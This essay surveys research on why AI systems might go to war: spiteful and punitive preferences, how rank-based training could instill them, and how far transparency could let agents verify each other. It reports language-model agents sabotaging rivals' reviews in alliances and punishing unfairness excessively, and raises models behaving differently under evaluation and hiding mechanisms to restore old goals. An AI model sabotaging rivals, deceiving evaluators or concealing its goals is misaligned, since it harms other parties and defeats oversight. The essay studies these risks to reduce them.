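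DiGiovanni discusses two conditions that might prevent this. Under participation independence, A makes the same demand whether or not B takes part in the arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, A makes the demand it would have made if it had known beforehand that B would not take part. Suppose A demands 60 percent from everyone because it expects most opponents to accept a fallback, but would otherwise have demanded 50 percent. A meets participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Researchers have not settled which condition agents should require of each other.

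To check either condition, B has to know what A would have done in a situation that never arose. B cannot learn this by watching A, but might learn it from A's code. For this cause of war, mutual transparency may therefore be more useful for making a fallback trustworthy than for preventing incompatible demands.

DiGiovanni sees several weak points in the existing results. Agents may not commit independently, since one might announce its commitment early to influence the others. They might also base their demands on crude facts, such as whether an opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all, so an agent could still end up worse off for being willing to use one. The published version of the second design also offers its fallback too freely, which encourages opponents to exploit it.

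An agent can't use even a sound method if it has already ruled that method out. Suppose a developer forbids an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems would probably use safe Pareto improvements anyway, but thinks a hasty commitment by an AI system or its developers could prevent this. In his agenda, published in April 2026, he describes the models of the time as mostly poor at reasoning about the subject. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that researchers there had begun testing whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements.

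## What if an agent values the harm done by conflict?

Safe Pareto improvements help agents that would rather not fight but have failed to agree. The other remedies discussed so far, from inspection to lotteries, also depend on both sides wanting to avoid the losses from war. Fearon claimed that war is always wasteful in hindsight, but he set aside one exception, that states might "enjoy the activity of fighting for its own sake".

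### Ways of valuing conflict

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. A spiteful agent might give up $5 of its own to make a rival lose $20. It may be spiteful toward everyone or only toward members of a particular group.

An agent with a punitive preference wants to punish whoever refused its terms or broke a rule, even when punishing brings no further gain. Lehmann's *Fairness preferences as a cause of inefficient war* models a political leader who must decide whether to buy off an enemy, such as a terrorist group, or hunt it down. Some voters feel strongly that the enemy deserves punishment, and the leader wants to be re-elected. Macé and colleagues count vengefulness as a kind of spite, but an opponent can at least try not to provoke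 a vengeful agent. Clifton describes an extreme version called unforgivingness, in which an agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything less than its preferred settlement.

A sadist wants others to suffer. This differs from spite because an agent's plans can fail without the agent suffering, and an AI system might have plans but no feelings. The Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain* describes an experiment in which people could blast an innocent opponent with white noise. Among participants who scored high on a "dark" personality trait, only the sadists turned up the noise once they realized the opponent wouldn't fight back. They were also the only ones willing to spend extra time and energy for the chance to blast the opponent.

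Sadism need not lead to war between A and B, since they could peacefully agree to let one of them torment a third party. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* therefore covers motives for causing suffering both within and outside conflict.

An agent could also enjoy fighting itself, regardless of the harm to its opponent, like a commander who would rather win a province in battle than receive it as a gift. In Fearon's model, this lowers the agent's cost of war. In the $100 example, where war costs each side $20, A normally accepts any share above $30. If A enjoyed fighting as much as an extra $20, it would want at least $50, and if it enjoyed fighting as much as an extra $40, no bargaining range would remain. Unlike a spiteful agent, such an agent might be content with a contest that harmed nobody.

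### What spite does to the bargaining range

Fearon did not model spite, but a small addition to his model can illustrate it. Suppose each agent values its own payoff minus α times the other's. At α = 0, an agent cares only about its own payoff. At α = 0.5, it values making the other side lose $2 as much as gaining $1 itself.

If A gets a share x of the prize, it values the settlement at x − α(1 − x). War gives A an average of p − cA and B an average of 1 − p − cB, so A values war at p − cA − α(1 − p − cB). Rearranging shows that A prefers the settlement if

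x > p − (cA − αcB)/(1 + α).

By the same steps, B prefers the settlement if

x < p + (cB − αcA)/(1 + α).

The gap between these limits is the width of the bargaining range:

(cA + cB)(1 − α)/(1 + α).

*Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (Sticher 2021) finds the same two limits for people in a civil war who dislike making concessions to an enemy.

If only A is spiteful, B's limit stays at p + cB, and the width is (cA + cB)/(1 + α). The table shows the shares of the $100 that A could receive in a settlement both sides prefer to war.

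| α | Both sides spiteful | Only A spiteful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $30 to $70 | $30 to $70 |
| 0.5 | $43.33 to $56.67 | $43.33 to $70 |
| 1 | None | $50 to $70 |
| 3 | None | $60 to $70 |

To see why the range shrinks, suppose α is 0.5 and B offers A $35. This is $5 more than A would get from war, but it leaves B with $65 instead of $30. A values the offer at 35 − 0.5 × 65 = 2.5 and war at 30 − 0.5 × 30 = 15, so A fights. Sticher points out that a deal near A's old minimum gives nearly all the benefit of peace to the enemy.

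When both sides have an α of 1, anything that pleases one displeases the other by the same amount. If they are spiteful to different degrees, the range closes once the product of their α values reaches 1. For example, there is no range if A has an α of 2 and B has an α of 0.5.

Klumpp and Mialon (2013), in *On Hatred*, show that a single completely hateful player is enough to make any two-player game zero-sum. Their completely hateful player gives no weight to its own payoff, which corresponds to an infinite α. At any lower level of spite, B can still make A an offer that both prefer to war, which is why some range always remains in the last column of the table.

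However, B may be unable to pay enough. Suppose A has an 80 percent chance of winning the $100 prize, war costs A $20 and B $40, and A's α is 3. On average, A gains $60 from war and B loses $20, so A values war at 60 + 3 × 20 = 120. A values receiving the whole prize at only 100, so B would have to give A the prize plus more than $5. B would pay up to $20 on top of the prize to avoid war, but if it has nothing beyond the prize to give, the two sides fight.

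### Agents that would rather punish than settle

An unforgiving agent won't accept less than a fixed minimum, however badly a war might go for it. Suppose A and B are dividing $100, and A insists on at least $60 and would otherwise punish B forever. An ordinary B will concede up to $70, so the two can settle, but they couldn't if A's minimum were $75. If B is also unforgiving and insists on $60 for itself, they can't settle because their minimums add up to $120.

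Clifton observes that two agents like this behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to commit. An agent that has bound itself to demand $60 loses by fighting, so it has reason to arrange a fallback in advance, but an unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent than accept a fallback of $40 each. A more destructive war might persuade an ordinary B to concede $75, but it would not persuade two unforgiving agents to concede.

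A binding lottery might prevent war. Suppose each agent regards any share below $60 as worthless and values war at 30 percent of getting its terms. A coin toss for the $60 share gives each a 50 percent chance of getting its terms, so both would accept it if neither could go back on the result. If they valued the punishment inflicted by war at more than half as much as getting their terms, they would refuse the toss.

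### Why knowledge cannot supply a settlement

Inspection prevents war by helping agents find or trust a settlement that both prefer to fighting. If A and B each have an α of 1.5, no such settlement exists in the $100 example, and perfect inspection would only confirm this.

Binding commitments don't solve the problem either. Even under the conditional commitments of Kalai and colleagues, each agent must still get at least what it can guarantee itself. Each of these agents can guarantee itself the value of war by fighting, and no division of the prize is worth that much to both.

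Such a war isn't wasteful by the agents' own standards, though it could still be a catastrophe for the people they are supposed to serve.

### What inspection can still change

Agents may wrongly believe they are in this situation. In *Logics of War* (2013), the political scientist Weisiger describes leaders who sincerely believe their opponent is aggressive by nature. They conclude that almost no settlement is acceptable and fight for unconditional surrender. Sometimes they infer this aggression from a preventive attack, which the opponent may have launched only because it feared its own decline. If B could read A's preferences, it could tell fear from a love of aggression, and the two might be able to negotiate.

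A's decision rule alone may not show whether A values harm or punishes only to deter. Many of the programs in program equilibria punish any opponent that departs from the agreed terms, even if their owners would hate to carry out the punishment. In *Measurement Research Agenda* (2024), Taylor similarly warns that researchers must distinguish punitiveness, a tendency to punish out of all proportion, from useful deterrence. One test is whether an agent would still punish when punishment could no longer influence anyone's behavior. People in economic games take revenge even on partners they know they will not meet again. With an AI system, B might be able to look for the answer in A's code before any such situation arose.

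If B finds that A is spiteful, it may attack sooner. B has less reason to wait for a better offer, and it knows that A will take opportunities to harm it even when A also loses by doing so. In Klumpp and Mialon's model of a contest between a strong side and a weak one, as the opponent becomes more hateful, the strong side fights harder and the weak side usually fights less hard.

They use the same reasoning to explain the American security strategy of 2002, which authorized pre-emptive force against terrorists and hostile states. The strategy described these states as hating the United States, and argued that traditional deterrence would fail against terrorists who sought martyrdom. If an enemy wants only to do harm, it makes sense to plan for everything the enemy could do rather than guess its intentions. But the United States applied this doctrine to Iraq and did not find the weapons of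 mass destruction it expected. Pre-emption is dangerous when a government has misjudged its opponent's motives or capabilities, and inspection could correct both mistakes.

Third parties that learn A is spiteful might also refuse to sell it computing capacity, or join B in an alliance. In the example where A wanted more than the whole $100, suppose an ally reduced A's chance of winning from 80 to 50 percent without changing the costs of war. A would then settle for anything above $75, and B would concede up to $90. An alliance doesn't always make a settlement possible, because the width of the range of deals both sides would accept doesn't depend on who is likely to win. If both sides are so spiteful that no such range exists, weakening A doesn't create one, although it might shorten the war or leave A unable to fight. Macé and colleagues add that spite could keep AI systems that share human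 values from forming alliances against those that don't.

The prospect of exclusion gives a spiteful agent a reason to refuse inspection, or to attack before others can act on what they find. But visible spite can also serve as a bargaining tool, because it can get the agent a better offer. If B makes the only offer in the $100 example, an ordinary A gets barely more than $30, while an A with an α of 0.5 gets more than $43.

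Knowing about A's spite would also help B design better penalties. In the earlier treaty example, a penalty of about 5.7 was enough to deter an ordinary A from breaking the treaty. B would lose the same amount if A broke it, and an A with an α of 0.5 values that loss at about 2.9, so the penalty has to be about 8.6. Klumpp and Mialon show that spite weakens penalties in this way but not payments from the offender to the victim, because a spiteful offender dislikes the victim's gain as well as its own loss. If A's hostage were computing capacity, 5.7 worth of it would still be enough if B could seize and use it, but A would have to put up 8.6 if B could only destroy it.

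An AI system that negotiates on behalf of people may be acting on their spite. Sticher argues that continued fighting entrenches hatred, that a lasting ceasefire may slowly reduce its influence on people's decisions, and that a major violation immediately revives it. Even leaders who would prefer to settle need their followers' support. B could search all of A's code, find no spite, and still get no acceptable offer, because A's instructions come from people who cannot bear to see B gain.

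### Mild spite and the other causes of war

Clifton gives little argument for his view that an agent is unlikely to find conflict costless, but human behavior offers some support. According to Macé and colleagues, few people have a general wish to do great harm to others, though the wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere. How far this applies to AI systems depends on their training.

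As Clifton warns, milder spite matters because it worsens every other cause of war. An α of 0.5 is enough to change the result in several of the earlier examples.

If both sides in the $100 example are overconfident, and each puts its own chance of winning at 60 percent, two ordinary agents can still settle because each will accept $40. Two agents with an α of 0.5 could not, because each would demand more than $53.

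Private information also becomes more likely to cause war. In the example where A may be strong or weak, an ordinary B makes the low offer, and so risks war, if it thinks the chance that A is strong is below 62 percent. If B has an α of 0.5, that threshold rises to 71 percent, because B also values leaving A with less.

A power shift that an ordinary B would tolerate can now lead to war. When A's chance of winning was going to rise only from 40 to 60 percent, B could get 10.88 by waiting and 9.6 by fighting, so it waited. A would get 9.12 if B waited and 6.4 if B fought. If B subtracts half of A's payoff from its own, waiting is worth 6.32 and fighting is worth 6.4, so B attacks.

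Spite changes the problem of incompatible demands even more. When each side could insist on $60 or accept $40, an ordinary agent did better to accept if the other was going to insist. With an α of 0.5, accepting $40 is worth 40 − 0.5 × 60 = 10, while war is worth 15. Insisting is also better against an opponent that accepts, so each side insists whatever the other does, which turns the game from Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma. A spiteful B would fight even if it read A's commitment in time, whereas an ordinary B would give way. Both sides would still do better than war if they could bind themselves to an even split, which is worth 25 to each.

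## How might AI systems come to have spiteful or punitive preferences?

Even mild spite can lead two AI systems to go to war over a dispute they would otherwise have settled. Few developers would want a spiteful system, but training adjusts a system until it scores well, without specifying its motives. Macé and colleagues suggest several ways in which a motive to harm others could emerge. Training may reward harm directly, the system may imitate vengeful people, or a visible willingness to take revenge may make others give way. A system could also learn to punish in training and then punish too readily in new situations.

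The focus is on preferences because an agent will generally try to preserve them. A preference for harm could therefore last longer than a bad habit that the agent has no reason to protect.

### Training that rewards rank

Suppose a developer is testing three AI systems in a series of games and will keep only the one with the highest total score. Near the end, one system, A, can give up 1 point to make another, B, lose 5.

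| | A's score | B's score | C's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A does nothing | 50 | 52 | 40 |
| A harms B | 49 | 47 | 40 |

Suppose a developer rewards AI systems by rank, and system A can take first place by giving up a point to harm system B. A developer who repeatedly selects systems this way will tend to keep those that harm their rivals whenever they lose little by it. If the developer instead rewarded each system in proportion to its score, A would only lose by harming B.

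In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld imagines a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which players can occasionally make an opponent lose 100 points, without being noticed or losing any points themselves. A player who cares only about its own score has no reason to do this, but a player who cares about rank always does, and would even give up a few of its own points for the chance.

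The incentive is weaker when there are more competitors. Suppose training rewards each system for its own score minus the average score of its rivals. With one rival, this is the same as an α of 1, which left no bargaining range when both sides had it. With ten rivals, α toward each is only 0.1, and the range in the $100 example shrinks from $40 to about $33. But Oesterheld points out that even with many competitors, if only two have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognize each other, games between them are effectively zero-sum. Systems that could read each other's code could easily recognize each other.

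A system trained this way might learn to harm rivals only when someone is ranking it, or it might come to value the harm itself. Hammond and colleagues say it is an open question whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance. They also note that selection continues after training, as developers and users abandon systems that do badly. They describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a cooperation game over many generations, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. The same selection pressure can evidently affect models differently. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, while GPT-4 agents started at around 70 percent and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60 percent.

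Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Reviews Gate Access*, had fifty language-model agents write and review papers for a simulated conference that accepted the top 27 percent. A reviewer could mark down a rival's paper, with a 1 percent risk of an audit and a two-round suspension. Agents without allies did this in 10 to 20 percent of the cases where they could. Members of five-agent alliances did it in 75 to 80 percent of such cases when running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and in 30 to 32 percent when running on Qwen3.7-Flash.

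Alliance members had a strategic reason for some of this sabotage, because a place taken from an outsider might go to an ally. But members still sabotaged more often than agents outside the alliances when Li and colleagues told members to count only their own papers. The rates were 39 percent compared with 12 percent for DeepSeek, and 26 percent compared with 15 percent for Qwen. A simple program that maximized the same payoff showed no such gap. This looks like spite toward outsiders, although the models may also have been acting as they thought loyal allies should, a pattern they could have learned from human writing.

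### Learning from vengeful people

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and developers then refine them with human demonstrations and judgments. Macé and colleagues warn that a system trained to imitate people who retaliate even when it harms them may acquire a desire to retaliate. They cite a 2019 review by Jackson and colleagues, which found that people don't consciously consider deterrence when they decide how to take revenge, and that they sometimes take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Human data could also teach a system to treat every negotiation as zero-sum, a common mistake among human negotiators.

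*Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models will give up points to punish unfairness toward someone else. In each round, one player split 30 points with another, either evenly or in their own favor, with 20 to 10 the most unequal split. An observer with 10 points could accept the split or give up between 0 and 9 points to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. Each round involved new players, so punishing could not improve anyone's later behavior toward the observer. The study compared 1,159 adults with 4,068 agents, divided equally among GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

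The models punished more than people did. The odds that o3-mini would punish were about 12 times the human odds, and for DeepSeek-R1 they were about 45 times. People punished more as the division became more unfair and less as punishing cost them more. The models' rate of punishment jumped when the division went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed about as high for worse divisions. At 16–14, the first player has taken one point more than an equal share, and the punishment takes away all 16. The models were also less sensitive to cost than people were, and GPT-3.5 punished more when it cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to cost more like people did.

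An agent with a punitive preference would behave this way, but the points were worth nothing to the models. Wu and colleagues also gave each agent the profile of a human participant, including how strongly that person reacted to injustice, so the models were partly acting out human characters. Asking a model to report its feelings made it more likely to punish. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that something like an emotion guides the decision, but it also means that one extra question can change how punitive a model appears.

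Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found a different pattern in Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. Groups of four agents contributed to a shared pot and could then pay to punish one another, with each token spent taking three from the target. In three of the six model sizes, agents who contributed more received more punishment, while the largest model tended to punish those who contributed less. People who punish generous contributors are often retaliating against those who punished them. Among the models, being punished in one round was almost unrelated to punishing others in the next, so the harm they did wasn't revenge. Teo warns that the choice of target also changed with the wording of the instructions.

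### Generosity that depends on the wording

Other experiments make language models look unusually fair. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked models to divide a sum of money with another player. If the other player refused the offer, the model kept everything, so a selfish model had no reason to offer anything. Most models favored offers close to half, but Gemma 3 offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered close to nothing. From these choices, Cook and colleagues estimated that most models were more averse to unequal outcomes than people typically are.

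The generosity often disappeared when the researchers described the same choice differently. When they presented the game as a currency trade, offers fell toward zero. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1 percent when advising the player with the money, but offered about 44 percent when one version of the instructions told it to take that player's role. The models' explanations also mentioned research on such games, so some models may have been repeating an answer they had learned.

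An agent that dislikes having less than others might be willing to destroy a richer rival's wealth, which could matter in a conflict. But Cook and colleagues' game gave the models no opportunity to do this. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu report estimates from games in which players could reject an unfair offer. GPT-4o's estimated dislike of having less than others was close to the human level (0.18 compared with 0.16), but its dislike of having more was much stronger than people's (0.67 compared with 0.24).

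These experiments show that models can produce costly punishment, indifference to cost and generosity without designers asking for them. They give little reason to think that a model has stable preferences that it would carry from a game into a real dispute. A model that punishes a 16–14 split when it plays an outraged observer might behave differently when it negotiates for a company.

### Revenge as a deterrent

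A developer might also make an AI system vengeful on purpose. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. Robert Frank applied this idea to emotions in *Passions within Reason* (1988). In one of his examples, a thief considers stealing a $200 briefcase whose owner would lose $300 in earnings by going to court. The thief can safely take it if the owner is coolly rational. But if the thief knows the owner would be angry enough to go to court anyway, he leaves the briefcase alone, and the owner never has to sue. Frank thought people could often recognize such a temperament, partly from expressions that are hard to fake.

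An AI system could show its code instead. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, quote a suggestion by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that a system might give itself a desire for revenge and then reveal it to discourage attacks. They set out three conditions under which an AI system would probably change its own goals:

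- It expects to do better by its old goals after the change.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Other agents can at least partly observe its goals.

Mutual transparency would meet the last condition. A system powerful enough to ignore everyone else would have no reason to make the change.

Suppose A can take 10 from B, and B can retaliate by giving up another 5 to make A lose 20. An ordinary B would not retaliate, because it would only add to its losses, so A attacks. If B values revenge at more than 5, it will retaliate, and if A can see this, A leaves B alone. But if A mistakes a vengeful B for an ordinary one, A attacks, B retaliates, and B loses 15 instead of 10. By its original values, B is better off becoming vengeful if A would recognize the change more than a third of the time.

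Developers may find spiteful or punitive preferences easy to instill. Chen and colleagues report that training GPT-4o on a few hundred examples noticeably changed the preferences revealed by its choices. The examples taught self-interest or a form of Kantian morality, but the same method might work for revenge.

A vengeful preference may also be more credible than a rule that requires retaliation. Once A has attacked, an ordinary B would want to delete the rule and save the 5 that retaliating would use up, while a B that wants revenge would still want to retaliate. B's owner could still retrain it. Miller and colleagues add that others may suspect a system of hiding a mechanism that will later restore its old goals.

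The same method can support demands as well as deterrence. Miller and colleagues expect that an agent that would hate to receive less than $80 of a $100 prize would probably get that much from an ordinary opponent, but that two such agents bargaining with each other would get nothing. They also consider an agent that hates giving in to blackmail, and note that blackmail is hard to define. A definition would have to distinguish someone who won't settle for less than $80 from a café that won't sell a latte for less than $3.95. An agent with a poor definition might punish ordinary bargaining.

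### Does visibility favor vengeful agents?

Economists have studied this question with models in which agents act on their preferences, but their actual payoffs determine which preferences spread. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) analyzes a population whose members meet in random pairs. A stable outcome must be efficient if agents can see each other's preferences. If they can't, it must be an equilibrium of the game, and an equilibrium can be inefficient, as mutual defection is in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

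The $100 example shows how being able to see each other's preferences can help agents avoid fighting. Suppose every agent in the population fights and gets $30. A new type that fights the old type but splits the money evenly with its own kind would get $30 from meetings with the old type and $50 from meetings with its own, so it would spread. This works only if it can tell which type it is facing. Dekel and colleagues show that, when agents don't randomize, an outcome must still be efficient to be stable even if agents see each other's preferences slightly imperfectly.

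This result is encouraging for peace, but it concerns only how agents behave, so it doesn't rule out vengeful preferences. The outcome is also efficient if nobody attacks because every agent is visibly vengeful. Such a peace could break down if an agent mistook an accident for an attack, because it would really want revenge.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, conclude that in almost every game, an agent can gain from some distortion of its preferences because of how opponents respond. The useful distortion may be kind or hostile, depending on the game. If generosity encourages generosity in return, an agent gains by being visibly kind. In Chicken, a driver who visibly enjoys crashes makes the other driver swerve.

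The two results differ partly because Dekel and colleagues allow any preferences to appear, including those of the new type that treats its own kind differently. If developers can only make a system more or less spiteful, that type may never appear. Each developer might then gain by adding some spite, because a visibly spiteful system can get better offers. If both developers keep adding it, the bargaining range eventually disappears.

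Neither result applies directly to a confrontation between a few powerful AI systems. In these models, efficient behavior spreads because agents meet many times and successful types multiply. Two rival AI systems might destroy each other in their first war, before a more successful type could replace them.

### Changing the training

The simplest remedy for rank-based incentives is to reward absolute scores. When a developer or tournament organizer needs a ranking, Oesterheld proposes in his article for the Cooperative AI Foundation that they divide the competitors into two groups. Each competitor plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it can't improve its rank by harming an opponent. However, each competitor then faces only about half as many opponents, which makes the ranking less reliable. The incentive to harm opponents could also return if outsiders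 combined the two groups' scores and treated the top scorer overall as the real winner.

Macé and colleagues suggest several other changes to training:

- Reward systems for benefiting others, to offset any rewards for harming them.
- Search for situations that provoke conflict, and penalize spiteful behavior in them.
- Replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, unless a safety method depends on having opponents.
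- Remove games like Chicken, in which one side's aggression makes it best for the other to back down.
- Tell the people who provide demonstrations how to avoid teaching spite, and filter the data that systems imitate.

Developers can't simply train a system never to punish, because the threat of punishment often keeps others cooperative. But ordinary training may not correct a punishment that is too harsh. Suppose agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If no agent betrays another, none carries out the punishment, so training never penalizes it for being wasteful. A system might also learn to want punishment because that is simpler than working out how much is needed each time. Hammond and colleagues call vengefulness a crude instrument and suggest that carefully calibrated punishments would usually work better.

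Chen and colleagues propose checking whether training has worked by estimating a system's preferences from economic games. They would retrain the system if necessary, then test it in new situations. A system might recognize a famous game and play fairly only for the test, so they recommend varying the payoffs and descriptions.

Macé and colleagues are not confident that these measures would work on a system whose goals had gone wrong in other ways. If some of a system's early motives become lasting goals, developers would need to predict which ones. If the early stages of training matter little, developers could instead change what the training rewards overall, but this would fail if the system only pretended to share the intended goal. Macé and colleagues think the work is worthwhile partly because some of the measures may require few resources.

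### Would a less spiteful AI get worse terms?

Macé and colleagues also consider the objection that other agents may offer an AI system less if they know it won't take revenge. In the $100 example, removing an α of 0.5 could lower B's offer from about $43 to about $30. This would be especially harmful if A shared human values and its rival did not.

They expect the effect to be small, because other agents may know little about what shaped A's preferences, or may already have committed to a way of bargaining that doesn't depend on those preferences. They also think efforts to reduce spite will matter most when developers have failed to give a system the goals they intended. In that case, worse terms for the system would not be a loss for human values. Overall, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

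Mutual transparency weakens part of this reply. If B can read A's preferences, B will know that A no longer values harming it and can reduce its offer. The rest of the reply still holds, since it doesn't depend on B's ignorance.

If A can bind itself to refuse anything below $43, it can get the better terms without being spiteful, because B would have the same reason to offer that much. The commitment could also limit how long A would punish B and include a fallback in case B had committed to an incompatible demand. But if A's owner could cancel the commitment at any time, B might take a real desire for revenge more seriously than the commitment.

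## How close could real AI systems come to full mutual knowledge?

A's desire for revenge can deter B, and A's commitments can reassure B, only if B can find them in A's code. B can do this in a program game because each player receives the full text of the other's decision rule. But most advanced AI systems in late 2026 are neural networks that their owners keep private. Duclaux and colleagues point out that another agent may only be able to ask such a system questions, or may know little more than which company built it.

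### Copying a network without understanding it

If A's owner hands over everything, B has A's weights (the billions of numbers adjusted during training) and a short program that uses them to calculate A's outputs. B can copy and run these files, but they contain no line such as "accept any share above $30". *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls this a representational bottleneck. One network can't make much sense of another's weights, partly because different weights can produce the same behavior.

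Duclaux and colleagues expect help from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal calculations do. They say much work remains before their theory applies to large language models in realistic settings.

One way around the problem is to let a readable program make the decision. Lin and colleagues' agents act through ordinary source code, which a language model rewrites after reading the opponent's code. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could also be prompts that a language model interprets. Two agents running on the same model might then need to compare only their prompts. But a program simple enough to read may be too simple to handle a dispute over territory or weapons, and the network that wrote it could replace it with another.

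Handing over the weights also gives B a working copy of A, which B could use for its own purposes. A's owner might refuse for this reason alone.

### Checking what is running, and where

B also needs to know that the files it inspected are the ones A is using. Hardware attestation can provide some evidence of this. The chip contains a secret key from its manufacturer. When it loads a file, it calculates a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file, and signs the fingerprint with the key. B can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the file it inspected.

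A signed fingerprint shows that a particular chip loaded a particular file, but not what the file will do. Anyone who extracts the chip's signing key could sign false fingerprints, and so could the manufacturer. B also has to repeat the check, since A's owner could load a different file afterwards. Because a language model's behavior depends on its instructions, its stored memories and the tools it can use, B would have to verify those too.

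Attestation can't show that A has no other chips. Weights are easy to copy, so A could show B a peaceful system in one data center and run an aggressive one in another. In the earlier arming example, A gave up its secret weapon program once inspection had at least a 75 percent chance of detecting it. If A could hide the program in any of ten data centers and B's inspectors chose which ones to visit at random, they would need to visit at least eight, because visiting seven gives only a 70 percent chance of detection. But if A has an eleventh data center that B doesn't know about, the inspectors could visit all ten and find nothing. A could also rent computing capacity from a third party or rely on people whose plans aren't in any code.

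### Predicting a system by running it

B can run A's files without understanding them, so it might simulate A to see what A does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies what happens when simulation has a cost. In its example, Alice is considering letting a company's AI system manage her $100,000. An honest system makes a $50,000 profit, which she and the company split equally, but a system that the company has told to steal takes everything. Without simulation, Alice expects theft and refuses.

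Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the system and learn exactly what it will do. In one equilibrium, she simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly, and the company cheats 7 percent of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. Some cheating remains because, if the company never cheated, Alice would stop paying for simulations and cheating would become profitable. In this example, each extra $1,000 in simulation cost raises the cheating rate by one percentage point, and at $20,000 Alice's average gain falls to zero.

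Simulation helps less if the system makes random choices that Alice can't predict. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so running a copy may reveal only the odds of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) shows that in a simple trust game of this kind, learning only the odds adds no equilibrium that is better for both players. With the numbers above, Alice does better to trust the system than to refuse as long as it steals less than 20 percent of the time. If the company knew that she would check, it would set the odds of stealing just below 20 percent. Alice would then gain almost nothing from trusting the system, so she wouldn't pay for the simulation.

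A simulation also has to look real to the system inside it. Duclaux and colleagues make the same point about testing. If B has seen only how A behaves in a set of tests, A can behave differently in any situation it can distinguish from them. AI developers already worry about models that recognize when someone is evaluating them.

Simulating A through a long crisis could take an enormous amount of computation, because B would have to simulate everything A might respond to. There may be no general shortcut, since related decision problems are intractable in the worst case (Saklakov, 2026, *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*).

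### How much transparency does cooperation need?

Real systems will therefore have only partial knowledge of each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. The belief is a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. At one extreme, the list always contains only the right program, as in an ordinary program game. At the other, the belief is the same whichever program the opponent is, so it reveals nothing about the opponent.

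Duclaux and colleagues tested the model on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator loses 1. Players chose from eight programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects and a length-limited version of FairBot. Each program added up the probabilities of the opponents it would have cooperated with under full transparency. It cooperated if the total reached a set level, which they call the program's caution.

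They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common. When programs needed a total of 50 percent to cooperate, full cooperation became an equilibrium at 14 percent transparency if beliefs reflected similarities in behavior, and at 7 percent if they reflected similarities in code. When programs needed 80 percent and beliefs reflected behavior, every equilibrium at 47 percent transparency was mutual defection. At 48 percent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency.

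A few outcomes depend on the assumed answer to an unsolved question in logic. Under the opposite answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

These thresholds are encouraging, but the players could choose only from the eight programs. A real developer could write a new program that looked like one of the cooperative ones and defected. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such fakes can remove the benefit of learning about an opponent's program. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes whatever move the player wants, then the equilibria in which players don't randomize have exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection.

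### Language models that read each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can predict what a program will do from its code. The models were given 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and predicted whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84 percent of the time with all names in the code replaced by meaningless strings. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. These models are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

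This accuracy could be enough to support cooperation. In the earlier dollar version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose B cooperates if it judges that A's program will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Let d be the chance that B recognizes a defecting program and f the chance that it mistakes a cooperative one for a defector. A expects 4 − 3d dollars if it defects and 3 − 3f if it cooperates. A expects at least as much from cooperating whenever d − f is at least one-third. If B is equally accurate with both kinds of program, B needs to be right only two-thirds of the time.

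However, nobody wrote the 239 programs to fool a language model. A would look for the program B was most likely to misread, so B's average accuracy could overstate its accuracy against A.

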